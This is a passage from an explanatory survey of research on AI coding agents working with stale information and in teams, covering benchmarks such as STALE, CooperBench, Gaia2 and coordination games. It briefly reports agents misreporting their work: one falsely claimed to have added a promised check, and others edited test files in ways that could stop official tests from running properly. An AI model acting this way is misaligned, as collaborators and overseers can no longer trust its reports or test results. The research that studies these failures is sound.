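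Guo and colleagues built their test cases from the histories of 21 popular Python projects, stored in Git, a program that keeps every saved version of a project. For each function, they took the current version as correct and went back through the history until they found an older version that made the project's automatic tests fail. They then put the old function into the current project. For example, in Requests, a library for fetching web pages, the old version of one function accepted two inputs and the current one accepts four, so restoring the old one made 131 of the project's 329 tests fail.

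This produced 24,332 cases, of which 8,461 passed quality checks. The researchers tested agents on 300 of them. In half, the old function was the one under test, and in the other half, the tested code depended on it. Every case had at least one visible test failure, so the benchmark leaves out missed updates whose harm goes unnoticed or appears much later.

An agent had 30 turns, and in each one it could inspect the project, propose a repair or ask a collaborator. The collaborator was another language model that had information about the update and the correct repair. A recovery counted only if every test gave the same result as in the current version.

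| Model | Found the changed file, working alone | Recovered, working alone | Recovered, able to ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.3% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 47.7% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 16.3% | 19.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.1% | 28.2% | 33.7% |

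(The Claude percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 300, so its test set may have been slightly different.)

Finding the changed file was much easier than repairing the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 44% of the cases in which it found the file, and DeepSeek-V2.5 repaired only 15%. The weakest models seldom found the right file. With a collaborator available, GPT-4o found the file in 39% of cases, compared with 14% without one, but its recovery rate rose only from 4% to 8%. These results don't demonstrate a belief-action gap, because an agent that has found the right file may still not know what the function should now do.

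The agents rarely asked for help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked most often, in just under 5% of its turns, or at most one or two questions per case. Each question used part of a notional budget, but halving or doubling that amount made almost no difference to how often agents asked. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini received full instructions at the start and recovered in 86% of cases, compared with 4% on its own. Those instructions drew on the correct solution, so the result shows that the model could carry out a repair when told how, but not how well it would have done if told only what had changed.

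All seven models date from 2024, so the recovery rates are a poor guide to current agents. Even with newer models, the task would be close to ordinary bug repair, because the out-of-date information is in the project's files and was never in the agent's own memory, and each case includes a log of the failed tests. *SWE-Shift* (2026), which compares benchmarks by when the change arrives, lists SyncMind as one where the agent's recovery begins from an already stale state. SyncMind doesn't include a comparison with equally hard bugs unrelated to a missed update, and it can't show how often an agent would notice a colleague's change unprompted. *SWE-Touch* (2026) is closer to that situation, because a simulated user makes an edit that conflicts with the task while the agent is still working on it.

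### Two correct patches and a wrong price

In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) study changes that show no fault until someone combines them. Their benchmark is called STALE. In their opening example, two workers edit the same price service, which starts with no cache and reads and writes prices directly in a database.

Worker A adds a cache, which keeps copies of prices that the service has already read. A's new `get_price` function returns the cached price, first copying it from the database if it isn't in the cache. The existing `update_price` function writes one new price to the database, and A edits it to also delete the cached copy, so that the next read has to fetch the new price.

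Worker B can't see any of this. B adds `bulk_update`, which writes many prices straight to the database.

Each worker's set of edits, or *patch*, is correct alone. With only A's patch, every price change goes through `update_price`, which clears the old copy. With only B's patch there is no cache, so every read returns the database's current price. The patches touch different lines, so Git merges them without reporting a conflict. The merged program then does this:

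| Step | Price in database | Price in cache | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | None | |
| Read the price | 100 | 100 | Returns 100, which is correct |
| Use `bulk_update` to set it to 80 | 80 | 100 | |
| Read the price again | 80 | 100 | Returns 100 instead of 80 |

Each worker relied on an assumption that the other's patch made false. B assumed that writing to the database was enough to change a price, which was true until A added the cache. A assumed that price changes went through `update_price`, which was true until B added another way to change prices. Rereading the original code would not have helped either worker, because both had understood it correctly.

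To measure such failures, Xia and colleagues run the same tests on each patch alone and on the merged program:

interference count = number of tests in F(A and B) that are in neither F(A) nor F(B)

Here F is the set of tests that fail. A test counts only if it passes with each patch alone and fails with both together. The merged program contains exactly the patches that the researchers tested individually, so random differences between agent runs can't produce the result. One fault may cause several tests to fail, so the researchers also record whether each run had any interference.

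Taken literally, this formula would miss the wrong price. A test for that fault has to call `bulk_update`, which doesn't exist in a program with only A's patch, so the test fails there too and isn't counted. In the experiments with scripted changes, the researchers evidently avoided this by checking the agent's work first with the agent's own patch and then with both patches. The problem may matter more for real pull requests.

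### Scripted changes and real pull requests

In the simplest experiments, Xia and colleagues added four small helper functions to a copy of Django, a Python framework for building websites. The agent had to write code that called all four. Meanwhile, a script changed some of the helpers by renaming them, adding a required input or changing the type of result they returned. An agent that didn't know about the changes averaged 2.50 failures per run. If the script changed one, two, three or four helpers equally often, it also averaged 2.50 changes per run, so each change caused a failure.

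This was almost inevitable, since code that calls a function by its old name can't work. The more informative result was that the average fell to 0.04 failures when the agent received a message of about 130 tokens (roughly 100 words) describing the change before it wrote its code.

The next experiments applied the same three kinds of change to 12 existing Django helpers. One of them, `phone2numeric`, turns the letters in a phone number into digits. The agent, running GPT-5.5, had to write a function that removed spaces and hyphens from a number and then used this helper. It called the helper by its old name, which the script had changed in the meantime. Across all 12 helpers, 105 of 108 runs had interference.

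When the agent received a message about the change, 89 of the 108 runs worked. In some of the others, the agent was correctly told that the helper required an extra input, but it responded by editing the helper itself, and its edit conflicted with the scripted one. The paper reports a 93% success rate among patches that merged cleanly, which implies that 12 of the 19 failures were merge conflicts.

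Xia and colleagues then looked for interference in real work. A *pull request* is a proposed change that a project's developers can review before merging it. From 685 merged Django pull requests, the researchers formed 4,262 pairs that edited at least one file in common. They kept the 417 pairs that could start from the same version of Django, merged without a text conflict and had working tests. A model of the GPT-5 class then wrote its own patch for each task in a pair without seeing the other. The researchers ran the model in two agent programs, for a total of 834 runs.

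| Tasks | Agent not told of the other change | Agent told |
|---|---|---|
| Invented helpers | 2.50 failures per run | 0.04 failures per run |
| Existing Django helpers, scripted changes | Interference in 105 of 108 runs | 89 of 108 runs worked |
| Pairs of real pull requests | Interference in 1 of 834 runs | Not tested |

The tasks explain most of the difference between 105 in 108 and 1 in 834. GPT-5.5 failed nearly every time with the scripted changes but had no interference in 72 runs on the most closely linked real pairs. The script always broke a helper that the agent's task required. Django's developers had merged both pull requests in every real pair, so review had probably removed any clash between them. For example, one pull request changed the inputs of a function called `as_sql`, and another added code that called it. They worked together because the new version still accepted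 the old inputs. The selection also removed pairs whose text conflicted, about 36% of a typical batch.

The count for real pairs was higher at first because of two grading mistakes. Agents sometimes edited the test files, which could stop the official tests from running properly. The researchers had also tested each patch alone with only its own tests, but tested the merged program with both sets. If patch B by itself broke one of patch A's tests, the failure first appeared after the merge and looked like interference. Nearly all the apparent interference disappeared when the researchers discarded the agents' test edits and ran every test in every condition.

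The correction may exclude too many tests. A pull request's own tests normally fail until its code is in place, so they fail when only the other patch is present. The formula then excludes them, even if they also fail after the merge. It could therefore miss clashes that break a new feature, and the paper doesn't explain how it treated such tests. When the researchers merged the original human patches, all the official tests passed in the pairs they examined. That result doesn't depend on the formula, but the agents had written different patches, so it may not apply to theirs.

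Neither 97% nor 0.1% is an estimate of how often this happens in everyday work, because the scripted experiments guarantee a breaking change in every run and the real pairs come from work that people had already made compatible. Estimating a realistic rate would require records of what agents produced in parallel before anyone reviewed or repaired it. Agents do have the opportunity to interfere with one another. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count of 33,596 pull requests written by agents, 79% of which were open at the same time as another agent's, but this count doesn't measure how much of the overlapping work fails.

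### Agents that can see each other's edits

The messages in STALE described finished changes completely and accurately. Agents working at the same time may have only unfinished changes to describe, so several systems let them watch each other's work or announce what they are about to do.

In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), up to five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a small web application in one shared document. Edits typically reached the other agents within 50 milliseconds, and the document never needed a manual merge. In a preliminary inspection of 60 runs, about 5% to 10% still had conflicts of meaning, such as duplicate declarations or mismatched data types. The paper also gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which can't average to 5% or 10%, so the true rate is very uncertain. Fast updates don't remove the problem entirely, because an agent may spend several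 seconds writing code that relies on what it last read.

In *AgentRoom* (2026), agents post their intentions and claim a file before editing it. The paper reports no conflicts of meaning in its main runs, but its tasks differ from Pugachev's, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. In a comparison using equal computation, the paper attributes the improvement to these messages, not to the shared document. Claiming a file stops two agents from editing it at once, but patches to different files can also clash, as Xia and colleagues point out.

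Agents can also interfere with each other outside the program they are writing. In one case from *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, a sub-agent created a file of test data, and another replaced it with its own file at the same location. The first sub-agent carried on with the wrong data and had no sign that the file had changed. In another case, a sub-agent replaced the computer's copy of Git, so later commands in the same run used the altered program.

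### How often to check

The first sub-agent could have noticed the swap by checking its file again before using it. But checking takes time, and an agent that checked everything before every step would get little done.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a robot needs 1 minute to check that its plan still makes sense, and any work it does after the plan has gone wrong is wasted until the next check. If it checks every n minutes and a change comes every m minutes on average, the fraction of its time that it loses is roughly

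1/n + n/(2m)

The first term is the time spent checking. The second is the wasted work, since a change comes on average halfway between two checks. The total is smallest when n = √(2m). With a change every 200 minutes, the robot should check every 20 minutes, and it loses 10% of its time. With a change every 50 minutes, it should check every 10 minutes, and it loses 20%, so four times as many changes call for only twice as many checks. With a change every 2 minutes, the formula gives a loss of 100%. The formula isn't accurate when changes are that frequent, but it's true that no schedule of checks will help much.

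Researchers studied this trade-off long before language models. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot that moves tiles across a grid to fill holes while avoiding obstacles. Objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets, even while the robot is thinking. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified Tileworld to show that a robot could benefit from committing to its plans.

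Pollack later repeated and extended this work in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, using a more complicated Tileworld in which the robot also had to manage its fuel and choose between several kinds of goal. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The least committed robot stopped to reconsider whenever it noticed a change, while the most committed seldom reconsidered before finishing its current plan.

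The most committed robot scored higher on average at every rate of change. Its advantage was largest at intermediate rates and statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest. When the world changed slowly, the robots had little to reconsider and plenty of time to do it. When it changed fastest, both robots failed at nearly everything. Beyond a certain point, making a robot more committed gave no further benefit.

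This result is compatible with the calculation above, in which a robot should check more often as the world changes faster. Reconsidering in Tileworld mostly meant weighing up new opportunities, many of which did not make the current plan wrong. Even a committed robot could interrupt its plan for an option that looked important enough. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against reacting to everything than against checking the particular facts a plan depends on, such as whether a file is still the right one.

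Tileworld also had no other agents. Objects came and went at a fixed average rate, so the rules of the world stayed the same and only the robot's information about the locations of objects went out of date. Nothing in the world adapted to the robot's habits, as another learning agent might.

### Worlds that change while a language model thinks

Many tests of language-model agents, including most coding tests, avoid this problem because the environment changes only when the agent acts. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) calls such environments synchronous and contrasts them with real-time environments, which change while the model reasons.

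*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, messages and a calendar. The simulation's clock keeps running while the model generates text. In an *adaptability* task, the user might be meeting a friend to view a property, and the agent has to update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. In a *time* task, the agent might have to message colleagues and order a cab if nobody has replied after three minutes. *Execution* tasks require a long series of actions but don't centre on changes or deadlines. The table gives GPT-5's success rates with three amounts of reasoning.

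| GPT-5's reasoning | Execution | Adaptability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 19.2% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 30.2% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 40.4% | 0.0% |

More reasoning improved the first two scores and made the last one worse. To find out why, Froger and colleagues reran the time tasks with the clock stopped while the model generated text. GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. The tasks and models were the same in both conditions, so the delay caused these losses. GPT-5 could complete about a third of the tasks, but acted too late when the clock was running.

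The lower scores for adaptability are harder to interpret. The program running the agents added alerts about important events to the model's input before its next step, so the failures can't all have happened because the model received no information about a change. But the adaptability tasks also differed from the execution tasks, and some of the gap may come from other kinds of difficulty. *DynaWeave* (2026) describes a method for adding events to existing static tasks, which would allow a fairer comparison because researchers could test an agent on both versions. The models in Froger and colleagues' main results date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well score higher.

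*Async-RBench* (2026) made a more direct comparison using nine agents that delegated work to sub-agents. Average success was 26.0% when results reached the main agent while it was still working and 29.7% when they arrived in batches, and all nine agents did better with batches. In some runs, the main agent finished before including a necessary result, or acted on an assumption before looking at the evidence.

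The researchers also made three of the agents rebuild their remaining plan after every result, much as Pollack's least committed robot reconsidered after every change. This raised the agents' scores for handling events by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and increased their calls to the model by 7.5% to 10.2%. Replanning helps little if the agent still doesn't look at the evidence before acting.

*LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) reports that current models can handle several tasks at once and react to new information without special training, if the surrounding program delivers that information while they work. In tests that included monitoring computer systems and playing video games, they didn't always beat models trained for the specific task, but they were much easier to adapt to new tasks.

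## Experiments that compare agents working alone and together

Xia and colleagues tested each coding agent's patch alone and then combined with another agent's patch. A broader experiment gives the same job first to one agent and then to several. The difference in success is the *solo-joint gap*, which some papers call the coordination gap or the collaboration gap. A gap shows that teamwork reduced success, but the cause could be poor messages, conflicting work, or each agent seeing only part of the job.

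### Two features in one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks built from 12 open-source projects. Each task involves adding two new features to the same version of a project. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote a joint solution for every group of features to prove that they can coexist. But in 77% of tasks, the researchers' separate solutions for the two features conflict, so two agents that ignore each other are likely to write conflicting code.

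In the solo condition, one agent writes both features. In the pair condition, each agent sees only its own feature's description and works in a separate copy of the project. The agents can't see each other's files, but they can send messages at any time, and each message appears in the partner's next prompt. A program then merges the two sets of edits and runs both features' tests on the result. The pair succeeds only if every test passes.

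| Model | Solo successes, out of 652 | Pair successes, out of 652 | Pair successes as a share of solo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 73% |

Khatua and colleagues report a 25% success rate for pairs of the two strongest models, which they describe as roughly half the solo rate. Their counts imply slightly smaller losses of 42% for GPT-5 and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Coding skill did not reliably predict how well a model cooperated. MiniMax-M2 was an average coder and lost the most, while the weakest model kept the largest share of its successes, perhaps because it had few to lose. The gap between solo and paired success was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

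In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, success would have fallen somewhat anyway, because more features had to work. If features succeed independently and two both work 68.6% of the time, each works about 83% of the time, so three would all work 57% of the time and four 47%. The measured rates are well below these, which suggests that larger groups also had more trouble coordinating. But the 46 tasks came from only three groups of features, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

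### What the messages achieved

GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 27.9% of tasks whether or not they could send messages. Messaging did not significantly improve results for any of the five models, although agents used up to 20% of their actions to send messages.

Messages did reduce merge conflicts for most of the models. Khatua and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing agreement about *where* to edit from agreement about *what* to write. In one failed run, two agents divided up the lines of a file but never discussed which parameter values their code should use. Conflicts occurred in 29% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first message, compared with 51% of other runs. The researchers didn't assign agents to plan early, so part of that difference may come from other ways the runs differed.

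The benchmark's merging method also hides some of the value of messages. If an ordinary merge fails, the benchmark tries keeping both agents' versions of the conflicting lines, and if that fails too, it uses a small language model to repair the conflict. Before these repairs, GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without, and Claude pairs succeeded in 16.7% with messages and 12.3% without. The repairs removed the difference, so for these two models, messages mainly prevented conflicts that software could fix anyway. Messages would have helped more in a project without automatic repairs.

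To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned a cause to each. In 42%, one agent had clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner couldn't verify this because the two were working in separate copies of the program. In the other 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example by not answering a direct question.

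The 42% look like cases of a belief-action gap, since the agent had the information it needed in its prompt. But the agent may not have understood or believed the message, and the researchers didn't test what the agents believed. When an agent falsely reports that it has finished work, its partner's belief is wrong from the start rather than out of date. A better example of out-of-date knowledge is the failure that Khatua and colleagues call *parameter flow*, in which one agent writes code for an interface that the other is changing.

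*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general list of failures. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) describe the list as 14 kinds in three groups: faulty specifications, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the work. Only misalignment needs a second agent. A single agent can also receive unclear instructions or stop without checking its work, so counting all of a team's failures overstates how many the teamwork caused. Albayaydh and colleagues also point out that researchers knew communication protocols and coordination overhead were difficult problems decades before language models existed.

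### How much of the gap comes from isolation

A solo agent in CooperBench can see all its own edits, while an agent in a pair can't see any of its partner's, so the comparison changes both the number of agents and how much of the work each one can see. Researchers who test only the merged program, without also testing each patch alone as Xia and colleagues did, can't tell whether a pair failed through interference or because one agent's own feature was faulty.

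*WideSWE* (2026) tested the effect of isolation on 89 tasks that need changes in several code repositories. A single run that could see every repository completed 36 tasks. Separate runs that each saw one repository, and weren't asked to cooperate, completed 32. Twelve tasks succeeded only in the single run and eight only in the separate runs, a difference that chance could easily produce. Isolation therefore did little measurable harm, but the separate runs had more computation in total because each had a full budget. They also edited different repositories, so they couldn't overwrite each other's lines.

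Another kind of experiment keeps two agents but lets them share their edits. CooperBench (2026) reports results from May 2026 for two agents that share a Git repository, and for teams with a lead agent, a shared task list and a shared notepad.

| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 362 of 652 (56%) | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents sharing a Git repository | 329 of 645 (51%) | 3 min 26 s |
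| Lead-and-member team | 390 of 636 (61%) | 4 min 23 s |
| Lead-and-member team without its set protocol | 403 of 651 (62%) | 4 min 6 s |

Here two agents that shared edits were 5 percentage points behind one agent, compared with 20 points for GPT-5 in the original study. Access to each other's edits may explain much of the improvement, but the model and the program that ran the agents may also have changed. The lead-and-member teams beat a single agent but took longer.

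Using a newer model wasn't enough to close the gap between pairs and single agents. In *Relic* (2026), which presents a system for organising teams of agents, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 26 of 47 CooperBench tasks alone and 13 as an ordinary pair. Two agents using the same model with the Relic system completed 28. That is more than twice as many as the ordinary pair, but only two more than the single agent, which is too small a difference to show that the team was better.

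On a larger set of 469 tasks, the Relic system succeeded in 79%, compared with 59% for two agents with shared Git and 74% for the best lead-and-member team in the released results. The original set had 652 tasks, but the researchers left out those they judged to be broken. If they were right, the original success rates were too low for both solo agents and pairs, and the size of the gap between them is less certain.

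Teams are more likely to succeed when a job divides into largely independent parts. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) describes Co-Coder, a system that maps the dependencies between a program's parts as a graph and tries to give closely linked parts to the same agent. The researchers compared it with a single agent that wrote the whole program and with a team that had one agent per file, all using GPT-5 mini. According to *Claim Plane* (2026), Co-Coder improved accuracy, cost and completion time when there were few dependencies between different agents' parts.

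CooperBench, by contrast, uses features chosen to overlap. A software manager would often give two such features to the same person, so the benchmark's gap between agents working alone and together is not a good estimate of how much ordinary teamwork lowers performance.

### Half a maze each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, included a condition that makes the effect of divided information easier to separate. They tested 32 language models on mazes of 6 by 6 cells in three ways:

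- One agent receives the full map.
- One agent receives two copies of the map, each with about half its cells hidden. Together, the copies show the whole maze.
- Two copies of the same model receive one of these partial maps each. They have up to 50 turns of conversation and must agree on every move.

The score measures how much of the route the agents completed:

score = (a − b) / a

Here a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. If the shortest route has 8 steps and the agents stop 2 steps from the goal, they score 0.75. A pair that ends further from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

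About half the models solved nearly every maze with the full map. About a third did significantly worse with two partial maps, so combining the information was difficult even for one agent. Nearly all the models did worse again in pairs, where they also had to exchange the information in words and agree on the moves. Split information can't account for this second drop, because the single agent had received the same two partial maps.

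Two copies of Grok 3 had accurate maps but misunderstood each other because they read coordinates in different orders. The first gave a cell's position as (1, 2), meaning row 1, column 2. The second took the first number to be the column, so it looked at a different cell. They had agreed on the start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5), but this didn't expose the misunderstanding because those positions are the same in both systems. The first agent had also misreported part of its own map, which made matters worse.

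The order of speaking also mattered. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second. In the examples the researchers examined, o3 opened by defining a coordinate system, stating the starting position and asking for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1 mini spoke first, it explained the map's symbols but did not define a coordinate system, and o3 partly copied its style and planned only the next few steps.

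Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the opening message and left the rest of the maze to two copies of a weaker model. This substantially raised the weaker models' scores, even though o3 had seen only half the map and couldn't give them the route. o3 helped less the later it joined the conversation. Because the researchers controlled when o3 took part, these results are stronger evidence that a clear start helps than the link between early planning and fewer conflicts in CooperBench.

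The maze never changes during these experiments, and the models don't retrain. The results therefore show how much an agent's success depends on its partner, but not what happens when the partner learns. A model's messages respond to the conversation, as o3's imitation shows, but they come from a fixed policy, like tit-for-tat. The same limit applies to CooperBench, where the project's files change as the agents work but the models learn nothing from one task to the next. To measure the effect of a learning partner, researchers could train one model between sessions, keep the other fixed, and test whether the pair's success on the same mazes changes.

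### Sending moves or probabilities

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a different group, examines what agents should send each other when messages have to be short. An agent could send only its preferred move or a probability for every possible move.

An example from their theoretical analysis shows why this matters. Alice and Bob must choose between actions 0 and 1. There are three clues, b₁, b₂ and b₃, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. The probability that action 1 is correct is

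0.5 + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃

Suppose b₁ and b₃ are +1 and b₂ is −1. The probability is then 0.45, so action 0 is the better choice. Alice speaks first and doesn't know b₂, so the last two terms average out to zero for her. She estimates 0.70 and sends "action 1". Bob infers that b₁ is +1, calculates 0.55 and also sends "action 1". He would have sent the same message if b₂ had been +1, so Alice learns nothing from it and chooses action 1, the worse choice. If Bob sends his estimate of 0.55 instead, Alice can work out that b₂ is −1, calculate 0.45 and choose action 0. With these numbers, agents that exchange only actions make the worse choice a quarter of the time, no matter how many more rounds they talk.

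The argument requires the probabilities to be *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that actions to which an agent gives a probability of 70% are correct 70% of the time. The researchers tested four language models on a version of the maze task with one correct route per maze, letting the agents exchange messages for four rounds before each move. Sharing the models' stated probabilities worked no better than sharing moves for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1 mini.

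Shi and colleagues then trained a small network on 100 mazes with known answers to correct the stated probabilities before passing them on. After four rounds, each model's average success was at least double what it was with uncorrected probabilities, but it remained well below what most of the models achieved alone with the full map.

Better cooperation explains only part of the improvement. The mazes run from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule that replaced any preference for up or left with equal probabilities for down and right worked about as well as the trained correction for GPT-5.4 nano and slightly less well for GPT-5. Much of the smaller model's improvement therefore seems to have come from the layout of the mazes rather than a more accurate estimate of what its partner knew.

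Longer messages didn't help. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 nano solved almost no mazes when they passed on their full responses, including explanations. GPT-5.4 nano can read a maze and plan a route, since it solves more than 85% of the same mazes when it sees the full map. The difficulty was in using another agent's long description of half a maze.

### Guessing a convention

Some partners can't exchange messages, so each must guess how the other will interpret their actions. This is a case of *zero-shot coordination*, the general problem of independently developed agents having to work together without practising or agreeing on a plan first. Reinforcement learners faced the same problem in cross-play. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on several small games of this kind.

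In the paper's main example, Cat and Dog, Alice sees a cat or a dog on her side of a wall. She can switch on a light on Bob's side or leave it off without losing points. She can also remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, which loses the pair 5 points, or end the game, which earns 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can name the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or stop and earn half a point.

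Removing the wall gives the pair 10 − 5 = 5 points for certain, provided Bob names the animal he sees. If Alice uses the light and Bob reads it as she intended with probability q, the pair can expect

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10

This is more than 5 only if q is above 3/4. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good conventions, so without a reason to prefer one, q is 1/2, the expected score is zero, and Alice should remove the wall.

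Many models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched it on for a cat and did well with a copy of itself. But in one game it was paired with GPT-5.2, which took the light to mean a dog. Each model's written reasoning described its own choice as the usual or natural one. Across pairs of different models, the average score was well below the 5 points available for certain.

A smaller comparison used some newer models, with five games for each pair. The table gives the average score when the model in each row played Alice.

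| Alice | Bob is Grok 4.5 | Bob is Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bob is DeepSeek V3.2 | Bob is GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1 | 3 | 7 | −1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 in every game as Alice, which is possible only if it always removed the wall. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 7 with a copy of itself and −1 with two of the other models. Each pair played only five games, so the averages that involve guessing are very uncertain, some by about 4 points either way. Even so, comparing the second row with the others shows the value of a safe choice when the partner is unknown.

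The agents guessed wrongly here because one assumed a convention that had never been correct for its partner, so these mistakes aren't cases of knowledge going out of date. They are closer to the arbitrary codes that Gessler and colleagues' agents invented while learning to make soup together. Hayler and colleagues also say that their tests can't distinguish poor reasoning about a partner's beliefs from a failure to notice that no convention exists.

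The models' choices depended on details that should have made no difference. The GPT models removed the wall more often when the signals were red and blue lights instead of "light on" and "light off", although the rewards were the same. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of trials, but in only about 5% when it was told that its partner was an identical copy of itself. In that case, it switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information.

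Shared associations can also help. In another game, one player shows a card from its own hand to hint at which of its partner's cards is the target. Models that chose their moves by reasoning in text did as well as human players and used similar strategies. The hints worked because both players made the same everyday links between the cards' features.

### More reasoning and shared principles

More capable models were not reliably better at Cat and Dog. Qwen3-14B nearly always removed the wall, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched the light on regardless of what it saw. More reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.2 to 0.9, because its reasoning more often led it to assume that its partner shared a particular convention. Hayler and colleagues found that three newer models instead removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer.

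| Model playing Alice | Removed the wall, low reasoning | Medium reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

The size of the effect varied greatly, and GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Some models may use the extra reasoning to notice that the light is ambiguous, while others may use it to justify a guess.

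A short set of written principles had a more consistent effect. The researchers told both agents to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, meaning one that the agents could swap for an equally good alternative. When each model played Cat and Dog with a copy of itself, this instruction raised the average score from −0.75 to 5 for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 4.5 to 5 for GPT-5.2. Neither model lost points in any of its 100 games. The instruction also reduced the rate of serious failures in six of nine different games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2.

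The method assumes that developers who build agents separately can agree on the text in advance. This is easier than agreeing on what every signal means in every game, but it still requires coordination. The method also helped agents less when they wrote a complete program for playing the game instead of choosing one move at a time. Their failure rates barely changed in most games.

The instruction made agents too cautious in a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, where Alice tells Bob about levers instead of animals. Without it, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points out of a possible 100 and GPT-5.2 averaged 83. With the instruction, both scored exactly 50, because they revealed the answer in every round and never tried to establish a signal.

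A signal is worth the risk here because the agents can learn from their first attempt. Suppose Alice uses a signal, Bob guesses what it means, and both see the result. Half the time he is right, and they can earn 10 points in every round, for a total of 100. Otherwise they lose 10 points in the first round, use the other meaning for the remaining nine, and finish with 80. The average is 90, compared with 50 for revealing the answer every time.

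A signal learned in this way can go out of date if the partner changes, for example because its developer retrains or replaces it. Suppose Bob's reading of the signal reverses with probability f before each round, and Alice always relies on his reading from the round before. She is then right with probability 1 − f, and the pair can expect 10 − 20f points per round. When f is above 1/4, this is less than the 5 points they would earn by revealing the answer, which works however Bob reads the signal.

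## Experiments that measure what an agent knows separately from what it does

The CooperBench agents that ignored their partner's plan failed their tasks, but failure alone doesn't show whether they lacked the necessary knowledge or didn't act on it. Other researchers have measured belief and action separately in the same agent. They have to measure the belief that the action requires. The traveller, for example, knew that one of the two roads led to prosperity, but choosing a road required knowing which one.

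### Ways of measuring a belief

The simplest method is to ask an agent what it knows and then observe what it does. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked 18 language models which tools, such as a search engine, they would need for each of 1,076 tasks, then gave them the tasks and recorded which tools they used. No tool was necessary for 398 of the tasks. GPT-5 said so for 94% of these, but it completed only 59% without using a tool. In at least 35%, it therefore used a tool after correctly saying it didn't need one.

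The instruction-following version of Qwen3-235B erred in the other direction. Its answers indicated that it needed no tool in only 8% of these tasks, but it used none in 45%. An agent's answer to a direct question can therefore be better or worse than its behaviour. A question may also prompt an agent to consider something it would otherwise have overlooked.

A second method examines a language model's internal state instead of asking it questions. The model processes text by passing lists of numbers, called *activations*, through a series of layers. Researchers can record the activations just before the model chooses an action and train a small separate program, called a *probe*, to predict a fact from them, such as an opponent's card. If the probe predicts correctly on new cases, the activations contain information about that fact. But the model may not use this information, and a powerful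 probe may compute the fact from other information in the activations.

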